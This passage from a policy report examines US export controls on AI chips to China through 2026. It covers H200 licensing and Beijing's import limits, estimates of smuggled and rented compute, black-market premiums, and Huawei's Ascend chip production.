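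Far fewer chips reached Chinese users. By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in the quarter ending on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips.

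| Stage | Number of chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD |
| Approved by BIS in the same period | 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD |
| Beijing's reported limit in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | H200 |
| Sold by Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | About 89,000, if all cost $27,000 | Licensed Hopper chips |

About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to people who spoke to Reuters. That is far more than Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter could account for, and it is unclear who owned the chips. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

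On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, but Nvidia's dealings with China had come under new scrutiny in Washington, and Beijing was still blocking large imports. The financial loss was small. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the quarter's licensed sales at about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion. In 2025, by contrast, Nvidia had expected to lose H20 sales in a single quarter equal to 18 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue.

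### Sell or withhold

Supporters of the sales wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. Trump argued that the H200 would help American companies stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). On this view, Chinese chipmakers would have less money to spend on research, and Chinese engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware. The United States would still withhold Blackwell chips from China and could threaten to cut off the H200.

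John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, wanted to withhold the chips. He wrote that "aggregate computing power", more than the efficiency of each chip, would drive progress in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. On this view, every H200 sold to China narrows its compute gap with the United States, regardless of the effect on Huawei's sales.

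The two sides disagree mainly about whether an American chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. Suppose Chinese companies want 5 million H100-equivalents in a year and Chinese factories can make only 1 million. If the United States sells them 2 million, they have 3 million, and the Chinese factories still sell everything they make. Those factories start losing customers only when American sales pass 4 million, and by then China has all the compute it wants. While China is this short of chips, the dependence strategy cannot reduce Chinese chipmakers' sales much until Washington has given up most of the benefit of withholding American chips.

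The example leaves out some earlier effects. Chinese chipmakers might have to lower their prices, or lose their most demanding customers, well before they had chips left unsold. Those customers matter because they find faults in the software and help fix them. IFP answers that Beijing will make companies work with Huawei in any case. It reports that the government had already pushed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, and that this caused a training run to fail.

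Moolenaar had proposed a middle course in July 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Washington would allow sales of chips just slightly better than those China could make in quantity, and would raise the limit as China's chipmaking improved. American companies could then compete for Chinese customers without selling them chips much better than those they could buy at home.

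The H200 shows how hard such a limit would be to set. By IFP's figures it has only about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so it might seem to qualify. Moolenaar objected that Huawei had built the 910C with parts obtained illegally from Taiwan and South Korea, and that its next chip would be worse because it would rely on Chinese factories. A limit on each chip's performance also doesn't restrict how many chips are sold. A million chips, each slightly better than Huawei's, would add greatly to China's compute if Huawei could make only a few hundred thousand.

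Beijing's response was a further problem for the dependence strategy, which works only if the buyer cooperates. Beijing let in enough H200s to help Chinese laboratories train models, but kept out the large volumes that might have hurt Chinese chipmakers. The threat to stop sales was also weak, because chips already in data centres keep working for years.

### How much the sales could narrow the compute gap

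In December 2025, IFP modelled how H200 sales would affect compute. It compared the computing power of the chips that each country would acquire from 2026 production, in nine scenarios with different levels of Chinese demand. The United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China if it sold China no AI chips and nobody smuggled any. The lower figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which leading laboratories still usually use. The higher one assumes that they learn to make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips can do about three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and which Hopper and Huawei chips cannot do.

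With unlimited H200 sales, IFP's summary gives an advantage of 1.2 to 6.7 times. Its detailed results are 1.3 to 4.0 times with 8-bit arithmetic and 2.1 to 6.7 times with 4-bit. The lower figure in each range is for higher Chinese demand.

The model assumes that Chinese companies get only 70 per cent as much computing power from H200 clusters as the same money would buy in Blackwell clusters. It also assumes that the Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies, that smugglers still bring in some Blackwells, and that China's own factories produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies get from theirs.

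IFP's 70 per cent comes from comparing complete clusters:

1. A server with eight of the best Blackwell chips, the B300, performs 36 thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second and rents for $41.24 an hour. A server with eight H200s performs 16 thousand trillion and rents for $22.58.
2. Matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which cost $50.81 an hour, or 23 per cent more.
3. Those extra servers need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 52 per cent more electricity.
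4. Servers make up 71 per cent of the cost of the B300 cluster, networking 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent. The H200 cluster therefore costs about 1.45 times as much in total, which IFP rounds to 50 per cent extra.

A 50 per cent surcharge would make a leading training run more expensive for Chinese laboratories but would not prevent it. For running models, Nvidia advertises Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200. IFP divides that figure by 2 because few developers use 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 because engineers might connect H200s in larger groups, and by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper. That leaves Blackwell with an advantage of about 1.7 times. The division by 3.5 is the least certain, because Nvidia no longer sells the equipment that joined Hopper chips in such large groups. Industry experts told IFP that without this equipment, running typical large models would cost 2.5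 to 5 times as much on H200s as on Blackwell systems.

The unlimited sales in the model never happened, because the January rule capped exports and Beijing admitted far fewer chips than the cap allowed. IFP later estimated that one million H200s would have about four times the computing power of China's own output for the year, which gives a rough idea of the effect of smaller sales. If China's output is 1, the American total is 21 or 49, and a million H200s would raise China's total to about 5.

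| H200s reaching China in 2026 | American advantage with 8-bit arithmetic | American advantage with 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 times | 49 times |
| 89,000 | 15 times | 36 times |
| 200,000 | 12 times | 27 times |
| 1 million | 4 times | 10 times |

Even 89,000 chips would have reduced the ratio by about a quarter, because the model assumes that China makes so few of its own. If Chinese factories made twice as much as IFP assumed, the advantage without exports would halve, and each H200 sold would reduce it by less. The ratios also count only one year's new chips, while older chips stay in use. CSIS had put the American lead in the total number of accelerators at only about threefold at the end of 2025, so a 21-fold advantage in new chips would take some years to be fully reflected in each country's total computing power.

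### Chips for China and chips for American buyers

Exports could also reduce American compute directly. IFP's March 2026 paper distinguished between selling existing H200s and making new ones. For existing stock, it found only weak evidence that American buyers would lose out. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock. But the rental price of an H200 had risen over 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00. Chinese buyers were also reportedly paying less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that American online sellers charged, so some American companies might have bought the chips at the Chinese price.

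The evidence was much stronger for new production. The H200 needs advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and all three were scarce. TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply, and the three main memory makers had sold all their 2026 output. When Nvidia stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to its next-generation chips for American customers.

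IFP calculated the trade-off for memory. An H200 uses six memory stacks, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight of the same kind. Making 100,000 H200s could therefore delay about 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gained.

This calculation assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output. It also applies only to newly made chips, and the chips Nvidia already had in stock could have supplied most of what the volume limit allowed. But by the same arithmetic, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China used enough memory for about 187,500 B200s. Any of those H200s that ended up in the Hong Kong warehouses added nothing to either country's compute.

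The shortage also changes the usual argument about lost sales. If Nvidia can sell everything TSMC makes for it, it can fill another order in place of one lost in China, so the yearly cost to the sender (S) is close to zero for new chips. That cost would rise again if American demand weakened. BIS's supply test reflects this reasoning, though the rule did not explain how officials should apply the test.

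### Does it depend on how near superintelligence is?

Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 had set the goal of the largest possible lead, called the H200 decision "nuts". In Foreign Affairs in January 2026, he and Tal Feldman wrote that much of chip policy depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerates, they argued, Washington should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them.

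Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) accepted that framing and reached the opposite conclusion. It said a blockade might make sense if a few years' delay let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. But it argued that AI progress had levelled off, that enlarging models had "hit a wall", and that future gains would come from useful applications. In that case, the controls would only shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

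The claim of a plateau was wrong. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Models kept improving quickly in 2026 and completed even longer tasks.

Fast progress removes the reason Brookings gave for thinking superintelligence was not near, though it does not prove that it is. By the commentary's own logic, the case for withholding chips became stronger during 2026, because a year's delay matters more when models improve this quickly. But China's motive to sabotage American projects also grows as superintelligence gets nearer.

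Brookings also argued that the controls had limited effect, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had built capable models under them. Zhipu had done so with Chinese chips. The argument does not depend on the plateau, and it can be judged by the state of Chinese chips and models by late 2026.

### Controls as a bargaining chip

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticised both those who would sell advanced chips to China and those who would withhold them. It argued that chips are not a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls, better methods reduce the computing power a model needs, and countries gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as from having the best model. It also complained that Washington's policy changes made planning hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies supply the chip industry.

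Better methods also help the side with more chips, so the complaint about inconsistency is more persuasive. Within a year the US government had stopped and restarted sales of the H20, then allowed sales of the H200, which is almost seven times as powerful, while Congress considered bills to tighten the controls.

Beijing's refusals raise a more practical doubt about using chips in negotiations. Access to the H200 was worth a great deal to ByteDance and Tencent, but much less to the Chinese government, which wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Washington could therefore expect little in return for licences, except perhaps as part of the unwritten understanding that kept minerals flowing.

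On 20 November 2026, three days after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would keep its policy of allowing H200 sales to China, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Nvidia H200 China Sales Policy Stays* (2026). A week earlier he had backed tougher limits on chips.

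## 2024 to October 2026: estimates of smuggled and rented compute

While the American and Chinese governments argued over how many H200s could enter China, Chinese companies got much of their compute in other ways. Some bought chips smuggled into China in violation of American law. Others rented chips in data centres outside China, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. How much the export controls hampered Chinese AI developers, as intended, depends on the size of these two channels. Nobody has measured either directly, so the estimates rest on indictments, press investigations and customs records.

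### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the San Francisco research group Epoch AI, estimates how many restricted chips physically entered China in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the researchers estimated the total at both points.

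The supply-side estimate covers diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, excluding failed attempts. It totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

The list may include chips that never reached China, and it leaves out smuggling that nobody has discovered. Correcting for both gives:

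total smuggled = total alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of about 25 per cent, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end). It based this partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expected a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But Mint reports that the United States had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia.

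Suppose that half of the alleged total, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, reached China. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,410,000 |
| 25 per cent | 564,000 |
| 50 per cent | 282,000 |
| 80 per cent | 176,000 |

These figures are close to Epoch AI's own supply-side estimate, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. A low rate also magnifies any mistake in the list, because at 25 per cent, each listed chip counts as four in the estimate. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the 564,000 in the table falls to 342,000.

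Epoch AI estimated the size of the Chinese black market from the buyers' end. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. The model multiplies the number of dealers in 2024, estimated at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year, estimated at about 200 to 12,000. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. The result is a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

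Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on alleged diversions. The combined range is narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the two methods have different sources of error. Those sources overlap somewhat because both methods use the same press investigations. If a reporter missed a large dealer, both estimates would be too low.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

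Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department charged several of its employees and arrested an executive, alleging that they had diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment gives a definite figure only for the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the intermediary ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers arrived. The case was ongoing in late November 2026, according to Mint.

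The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less direct. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted but allows that none may have reached China. Chips waiting in a warehouse would leave the same gap. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Commerce Department also added the company to the Entity List that month. Neither the investigation nor the listing establishes that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

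Loan documents show that some of Nvidia's most powerful chips got into China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a data centre in Shanghai held a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which a Chinese company used as collateral, and another Blackwell server. Alice Huang had worked for Megaspeed, which in 2024 described the site to investors as its largest. But it is unclear how the rack got there, and Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* notes that nobody has confirmed Megaspeed's direct involvement.

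Courts have dealt with very little of the alleged total. Epoch AI cites a plea deal in a much smaller case, covering 1,776 H100s, or less than 1 per cent of the compute on its list. Prosecutions take years, so this is weak grounds for doubting large-scale smuggling, but the headline estimates depend heavily on unproved allegations.

### Other estimates and the customs records

The best-known earlier estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), gave a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adapted the CNAS model to 2025, when Blackwell chips were reaching the market in large numbers.

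| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

For both years, Epoch AI estimates 24 to 30 per cent more chips than the earlier estimate but 54 per cent more computing power. It thinks smugglers carried better chips than the earlier estimate assumed, with fewer old A100s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the black market largely on CNAS's work, so the similar chip counts do not independently confirm each other.

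ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both estimate that smuggling was higher in 2025 than in 2024. Tighter controls probably contributed to the increase. When the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips. The Financial Times found that over $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in the next three months.

Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that China's records show 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan's records do. Part of the discrepancy has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, whereas Taiwan records where the server was shipped, so a Taiwanese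 server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The 
category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

Prices are better evidence of smuggling than the discrepancy. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If a server with eight B200s costs $400,000, that would buy 27,500 servers, or about half a million H100-equivalents, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, but much of its data is private.

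Enforcement has sometimes reduced the trade. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The large trade that Nanos and colleagues found in 2026 suggests that the effect faded or that sellers moved to other countries.

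### How renting grew after May 2025

Chinese companies could already rent compute abroad before the Trump administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, because renting a chip does not move it across a border. The rule would have limited the practice indirectly, through quotas on chip imports by countries such as Malaysia. Shelving it removed a limit on how many chips would be available to rent, although Mint credits the decision with allowing Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad at all.

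Data centres then multiplied in Malaysia, which is on good terms with Beijing, has many Chinese speakers and welcomed the investment. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites whose tenants are probably Chinese in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Nearly all the overseas compute that ChinaTalk could link to Chinese tenants was in three Johor data centres. One operator, DayOne, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

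American policy had become inconsistent. ByteDance and Alibaba could rent Blackwell chips from other companies in Malaysia, but they could not own the less powerful H200 there. They had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without a decision. The House of Representatives twice passed a Remote Access Security Act to close this gap, but the first version stalled in the Senate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

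Renting had its own drawbacks. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew suitcases full of hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Tenants could also lose access suddenly, because some Southeast Asian operators wrote contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed.

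Renting gave Washington leverage that it did not have over smuggled chips or H200s already in China, which keep working whatever Washington decides. A rented chip is useful only while its owner provides the service, so the more Chinese laboratories came to depend on Johor, the more a cut-off would hurt them. Until Washington used that leverage in November 2026, however, renting gave them compute that the controls on chip sales were meant to deny them. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated in May that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60 per cent to what China had.

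### How much compute China has in total

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the compute available to China, including rented chips, and both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One estimate counts the chips, and its most certain part is the legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| A100s and similar chips bought before October 2022 | 63,000 |
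| A800s and H800s | 155,000 |
| H20s | 224,000 |
| AMD's MI308X | 22,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Rented and Chinese-made chips | About 1.9 million |
| Total | 2.8 million |

The figure for rented and Chinese-made chips is the total minus the others. ChinaTalk later wrote that it had put renting at more than a third of the total in April, which would be at least 930,000. It gives a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total.

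The other estimate, also from ChinaTalk, starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do:

1. Running chatbots, business services, video generators, surveillance and other applications takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously.
2. Chips in service work at only about 55 per cent of their capacity, so companies need 431,000 of them.
3. Training and research need another 128,000, based on DeepSeek's published training time and guesses about how many models other laboratories train. That brings the total to about 558,000.
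4. If only a fifth of China's chips are operating at any given moment, the country has five times that number, or 2.8 million.

The total depends heavily on the last step. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would give totals between 5.6 million and 1.9 million. It is also hard to explain why companies would pay far above the normal price for smuggled chips if four-fifths of the fleet were idle. The idle chips may be older, poorly connected or owned by companies that don't need them. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs, cheaper than the US* reports that the Financial Times once found small Chinese cloud companies renting out Nvidia chips for less than American ones charged, so some kinds of compute have been plentiful even under the controls. ChinaTalk's two analysts did not share their results until they had finished, but their agreement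 may still be partly luck.

Chinese government statistics are compatible with these totals but too vague to confirm them. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives China's official AI computing power at the end of June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops, or 2,185 billion billion operations a second, but doesn't give the bit length. At 16 bits, this would equal about 2.2 million H100s, and at 8 bits about 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's April figures imply at most about 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside China, with the rest rented abroad.

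### The Institute for Progress report of October 2026

The Institute for Progress gave a much larger total in October 2026. It estimated China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. About 65 per cent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, with rented compute rising from 1 million to 2.8 million.

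Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's 2.8 million and the 4.6 million could be due to timing, since the first figure is for April and the second is for the end of the year. If China's compute grew throughout 2026 at the rate the institute forecasts for 2027, it would take about nine months to rise from 2.8 to 4.6 million, which is roughly the time between the two dates.

Press reports also give slightly different shares for each source. Mint reports that the institute attributes 24 per cent of China's compute to renting and 22 per cent to smuggling. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* rounds these to nearly a quarter and a further fifth. If the total is 4.6 million, 24 per cent is 1.1 million. ServerNews gives 1 million for renting, which is 22 per cent of that total, and rounding can explain the difference. The 22 per cent for smuggling also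 comes to about 1 million, which would fit Epoch AI's 660,000 through 2025 plus about 350,000 more in 2026.

In November, ChinaTalk revised its model and estimated that renting provided about a fifth of China's compute supply, down from its April estimate of more than a third. It also estimated that rented compute, at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, made up a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The two shares can differ because laboratories train such models on large clusters, and rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China had about 6 million H100-equivalents, more than the institute's figure. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

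Estimates of the American lead differ for a similar reason. The institute reportedly gives the United States a 16-fold advantage in compute for training AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, and projects a sixfold advantage in 2027. It estimates that ending smuggling, unregulated renting and H200 sales would raise this to twelvefold. The institute's shares support an effect of about that size. If China lost 46 per cent of its compute, the American advantage would be 1.85 times as large, even before any change to H200 sales.

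By these estimates, nearly half of the compute available to China in 2026 came through channels that the controls on chip sales did not close. The controls still kept the total much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

### What the controls added to the price

If a smuggler can deliver a restricted chip, the controls act like a tax on the buyer. Epoch AI estimates that black-market prices are roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and it gives both prices for two cases. In one, about 2,000 chips with a normal price of $50 million sold for $103 million, 2.1 times as much. In the other, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, 1.3 times as much.

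The servers in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases had a manufacturer's price of about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost roughly $11 billion. A 30 per cent premium would have added about $3 billion over two years, and doubling the price would have added $11 billion. Nvidia had expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter of 2025, though the lost profit would have been smaller.

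Chinese dealers kept some of the premium, so it was not entirely a loss to China. Smuggling also reduced what the controls cost American companies, because Nvidia and the server makers still received their normal price for these chips.

But the premium leaves out the losses of companies that bought nothing. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 2 million H100-equivalents at the normal price, and doubling the price cut their purchases to 660,000. The companies that gave up the other 1.34 million valued them at between one and two times the normal price. If those values were evenly spread, the companies lost an average of about half the normal price on each, for a total of $11 billion, as much as the remaining buyers paid in premiums. The 2 million is invented, since nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, but any estimate based only on smugglers'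 prices is too low.

Buyers also had to weigh the premium on smuggled chips against the cost of using weaker ones. The Institute for Progress had estimated that an H200 cluster would cost about 50 per cent more than a Blackwell cluster with the same computing power. A company that could get H200s legally at the normal price would therefore have little reason to pay more than 1.5 times the normal price for a smuggled Blackwell. Older chips were still valuable. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports closed off much of the legal alternative to smuggled Blackwells, which allowed smugglers to charge more.

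Companies that rented compute in Johor could avoid the smugglers' premium. They paid the data centre's charges and the cost of moving their data, and they risked being cut off. For the largest Chinese laboratories, which could fill a whole overseas data centre, the controls probably raised the cost of compute by much less than the black-market premium. Smaller companies that needed chips inside China, or could not send their data abroad, had fewer ways to avoid that premium.

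## By late 2026: Chinese chips, the gap between models, and military use

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Washington can try to stop smuggling, renting and licensed sales, but it cannot forbid China from using chips that China makes itself, so how long the controls can limit Chinese compute depends on Chinese factories. The newest chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the Ascend 950, which performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but more than three times the speed of the H20.

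Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's are also several times faster, so Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, that figure reaches only 6 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations had also estimated 4 per cent for 2026, on assumptions meant to favour Huawei, and expected 2 per cent in 2027. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

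Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

80,000 Hours points out that only about 16 per cent of the chips contain Chinese-made HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

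### Memory and older lithography

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified memory, more than processors, as the main limit on Huawei's production. Huawei responded by splitting the 950 into two versions. Slow memory matters less when a language model is reading a prompt than when it is writing a reply, because during reading the chip can use each parameter for many tokens at once. The 950PR, meant for reading prompts, has memory that runs at 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT, meant for writing replies, has scarce HBM that runs at 4 terabytes per second. For a single user, a model that fills 70 gigabytes could write at most 23 tokens a second on the 950PR and 57 on the 950DT.

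China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. At the end of 2025 it used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 in 2028. Yet Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Its calculation multiplies two gaps:

Nvidia's advantage = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM

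In 2026 this gives 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. In 2028 it gives 11 × 9, or about 100. CXMT's expansion closes most of the gap in memory, but by then Nvidia will attach a much faster processor to each gigabyte.

Huawei's processors are slower than Nvidia's largely because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Huawei can use more silicon in each chip to make up for this, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If a factory had one defect for every five square centimetres, about 26 per cent of pieces the size of those in the 910C would be flawless, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller pieces in the 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller when it began to rely more on SMIC. It expects Huawei to match Nvidia's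 B200, a chip from late 2024, only in late 2028.

Huawei is more competitive at connecting chips. Its next system will join 8,192 of them in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But data travelling between distant chips must share links with other traffic, so the system's real speed depends heavily on how well engineers divide the work among the chips. Huawei's installations so far are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

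Epoch AI roughly estimates that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be about 15 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. China does somewhat better in memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

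### A larger share of the home market

Chinese chipmakers look far more successful when measured by sales. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures that Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, gave to a House committee. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese companies would take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market in 2026. Eight months earlier TrendForce had forecast about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Between the two forecasts, Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license.

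Sales figures for China exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and rarely include smuggled chips. Huawei can therefore dominate its home market while American-designed chips supply about 65 per cent of China's compute, as the Institute for Progress expects for 2027. A company can also gain market share because its competitor has left, without making enough chips to replace what the competitor sold.

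Huawei has brought forward the planned release of the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress did not expect Huawei to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. An earlier release would give Chinese laboratories a better chip sooner, but Huawei would still need HBM for each one. Other Chinese designers also want HBM, including Cambricon, which planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026.

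### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

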